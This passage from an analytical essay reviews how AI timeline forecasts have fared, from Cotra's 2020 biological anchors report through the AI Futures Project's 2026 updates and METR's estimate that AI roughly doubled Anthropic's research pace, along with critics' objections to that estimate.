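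In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributes this to the difficulty of the task. The image-recognition score was a fairly easy target, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to reduce compute. Later research found that the measured rate of progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and frontier AI is a hard one. Alexander adds that if Cotra had entered a range for algorithmic progress instead of a single rate, as Hobbhahn had recommended, a formal sensitivity analysis could have shown that this input was crucial.

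Crox's results don't fully support one of his claims. He writes that Crox recalculated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers and found artificial general intelligence in 2030, so correcting two growth rates is enough to give a forecast that looks good six years later. Correcting only the growth rates gives a date of late 2034. Crox gets to 2030 by also cutting the requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude.

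Some of the remaining error may come from the estimates of how much compute is required, but nobody can say how much until someone has trained the kind of AI being forecast. Alexander thinks the biological anchors have held up well. He argues that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. Crox's figure of 2 × 10³² FLOP is far below Davidson's 10³⁶, but it lies between the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors, so her report already treated it as plausible.

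### Replies to the retrospective

Some readers thought Alexander had been too lenient with the 2020 report. A reply on the forum LessWrong argued that the source of each estimate matters. If someone multiplies five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of about two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of four or five. But a guess with no connection to the real quantity ruins the product, however careful the others are. The reply took the evolution anchor as a sign of this problem, because over 90% of the computation it counts took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms. It argued that the problem remains even if the extreme anchors cancel out, because an author who would include one of them may have chosen the middle ones no better.

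The argument has some force against the requirement but much less against the other half of the model, in which Cotra extended measurable trends. The projections of spending and chip prices there were each off by a factor of about three, in opposite directions.

In the same reply, the reader disputed Alexander's view that no paradigm change had upset the forecast. The reader argued that GPT-5 had broken OpenAI's pattern of far larger training runs with each generation, yet progress hadn't slowed because of test-time compute, or letting a finished model work on a question for longer. Another reader answered that this soon costs more than hiring a person, and that the gain is small next to the many orders of magnitude that developers got from larger training runs.

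If the reply is right, it matters for spending too. Customers pay for test-time compute with each answer, and Cotra's spending path doesn't include it. So a developer could improve its product for a year or two without setting a new record for the cost of a training run, which is roughly what happened after Grok 4.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about advanced AI long before the 2020 report, argued at the time that the anchors were uninformative and that some new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. He expected AI well before 2050, either because deep learning would work soon or because researchers would find something better. Alexander gives him credit for that reasoning, though the new paradigm hasn't appeared. In the discussion of the retrospective, Yudkowsky added that a 169-page report with equations deserves no credit for its length, only for the accuracy of its conclusion.

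By that standard the 2020 report did badly, since nearly every forecaster who has revised its inputs now gives a much earlier date than 2050. But the final date alone doesn't show which part of the model needs repair. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, has described putting his own inputs into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting about 2030. His main change was to replace the biological anchors with his own estimate of the computation required. This suggests that the model's structure was sound enough. It also means that the spreadsheet's output largely reflected the beliefs of whoever filled it in, at least about the computation required.

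### Task lengths, coding speed and revenue

The AI Futures Project based its forecast on measurements of AI systems instead of the brain. Its December 2025 model estimates how much effective compute it takes to build an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's programmers. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI completes with a given reliability.

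The new model gave later dates than the one behind the group's scenario AI 2027. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the date for a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder", moved about five years later, from early 2027 to the end of 2031. The group broke the delay down as follows:

- about two years because AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding
- about one year from new estimates of the time-horizon trend and related inputs
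- about one year from slower growth in the leading company's computation and staff
- about one year from counting computation for experiments as something research needs

The last two items are what remains of the spending path. The model takes the leading AI project's computation in each year as given and doesn't estimate what anyone would pay for it. Slower growth in that computation delays the milestone, as a lower spending path did in Cotra's model, but here slower growth and slower hiring together account for one year of delay. In most of the group's simulations, most of the progress comes from software.

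*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and found that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had depicted, a figure later raised to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to take longer because they thought growth in training compute and the research workforce would slow.

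Two months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The new time horizons were growing faster than they had expected, so Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he reduced the task length he thought an Automated Coder must handle with 80% reliability from three years to one. They mention that revenue from Anthropic's coding tool passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. They don't list a change in the expected cost of a training run among their reasons.

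In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to estimate the requirement, because nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If uplift minus one grows exponentially, the time left is:

months to Automated Coder = T × log₂((U_AC − 1) ÷ (U_now − 1))

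Kokotajlo set the present uplift (U_now) at 2, the uplift an Automated Coder would give (U_AC) at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus one (T) at five months. With these values, uplift reaches the Automated Coder level 21 months after August 2026, in spring 2028.

The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to observe. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4 in April, and the group derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the company's surveys. Those values give spring 2027, nine months after August. Kokotajlo took an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, from a METR study whose results METR itself thought too low. With his doubling time, that gives spring 2030. The forecast therefore shifts by three years depending on how much programmers gain from AI, and people are bad at judging their own gains.

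The other new method uses revenue to gauge AI ability, not to work out what a company can afford. In the group's data, the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The forecaster guesses what revenue a company would have once it had an Automated Coder.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same answer, which gave him some confidence. The dates moved only slightly. Brendan Halstead noted that since December the computation series hadn't changed, while he had become more optimistic about AI companies' capital expenditure. The group thus kept the same spending input during a year in which companies raised their investment plans by hundreds of billions of dollars. That would have been hard to defend in Cotra's model. It probably matters less here, because current uplift, revenue and time horizons already reflect the computation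 that developers have bought, and only future growth depends on the series.

### November 2026: AI that speeds up AI research

On 5 November 2026, METR published findings from four of its researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

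Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This stage comes after the Automated Coder and is reached when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human ones. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

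They calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times faster, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They then tried several simple extrapolations, including of research judgement, self-reported productivity gains and the share of R&D tasks that Anthropic has automated, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of the full model that matched the speed-up, the median was February 2027.

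That last result depends heavily on METR's central estimate. Applied to METR's range, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4. Runs that are very unlikely under a model are also a weak basis for a forecast, because the observation may be wrong or the model may have the wrong structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

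Cotra, who had joined METR by then, was also no longer expecting timelines of decades. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though she also asked for much more and better concrete evidence. Anthropic had redacted the most important data in METR's report, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the central estimate.

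Others accepted the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi gave a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and thought that many people were only then reacting to things the companies had been saying for months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does there. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, and the ones AI could complete were much shorter. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied.

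Karthik Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) makes the objection that bears most directly on spending. METR had found that faster growth in training computation wasn't a large part of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli pointed out that it hadn't ruled out faster growth in computation for experiments. He thought it very likely that Anthropic had increased this computation, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth of experimental computation makes overall progress 1.24 times faster, with no extra help from AI.

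Tadepalli also doubted the self-reported gains. His earlier calculation had attributed most of the acceleration to AI making each researcher seven times faster. He calculated that, under the same assumptions, Anthropic should be willing to fire 98% of its researchers before giving up its best models, which he found hard to believe. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up, the median answer was 30% of their team's computation or 40% of its staff. This implies that AI makes them about 1.3 times faster and speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

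Together, experiments at 1.24 and AI labour at about 1.11 make progress 1.4 times faster. This reaches the bottom of METR's range but accounts for less than half of a doubling. Tadepalli expects the true contribution of AI to be somewhat higher than the survey implies. But if he is right about experiments, the November forecasts credit AI improving itself with some progress that came from Anthropic spending money on chips for research instead of on a larger final run. If that spending then stopped growing so fast, the dates they forecast would be too early.
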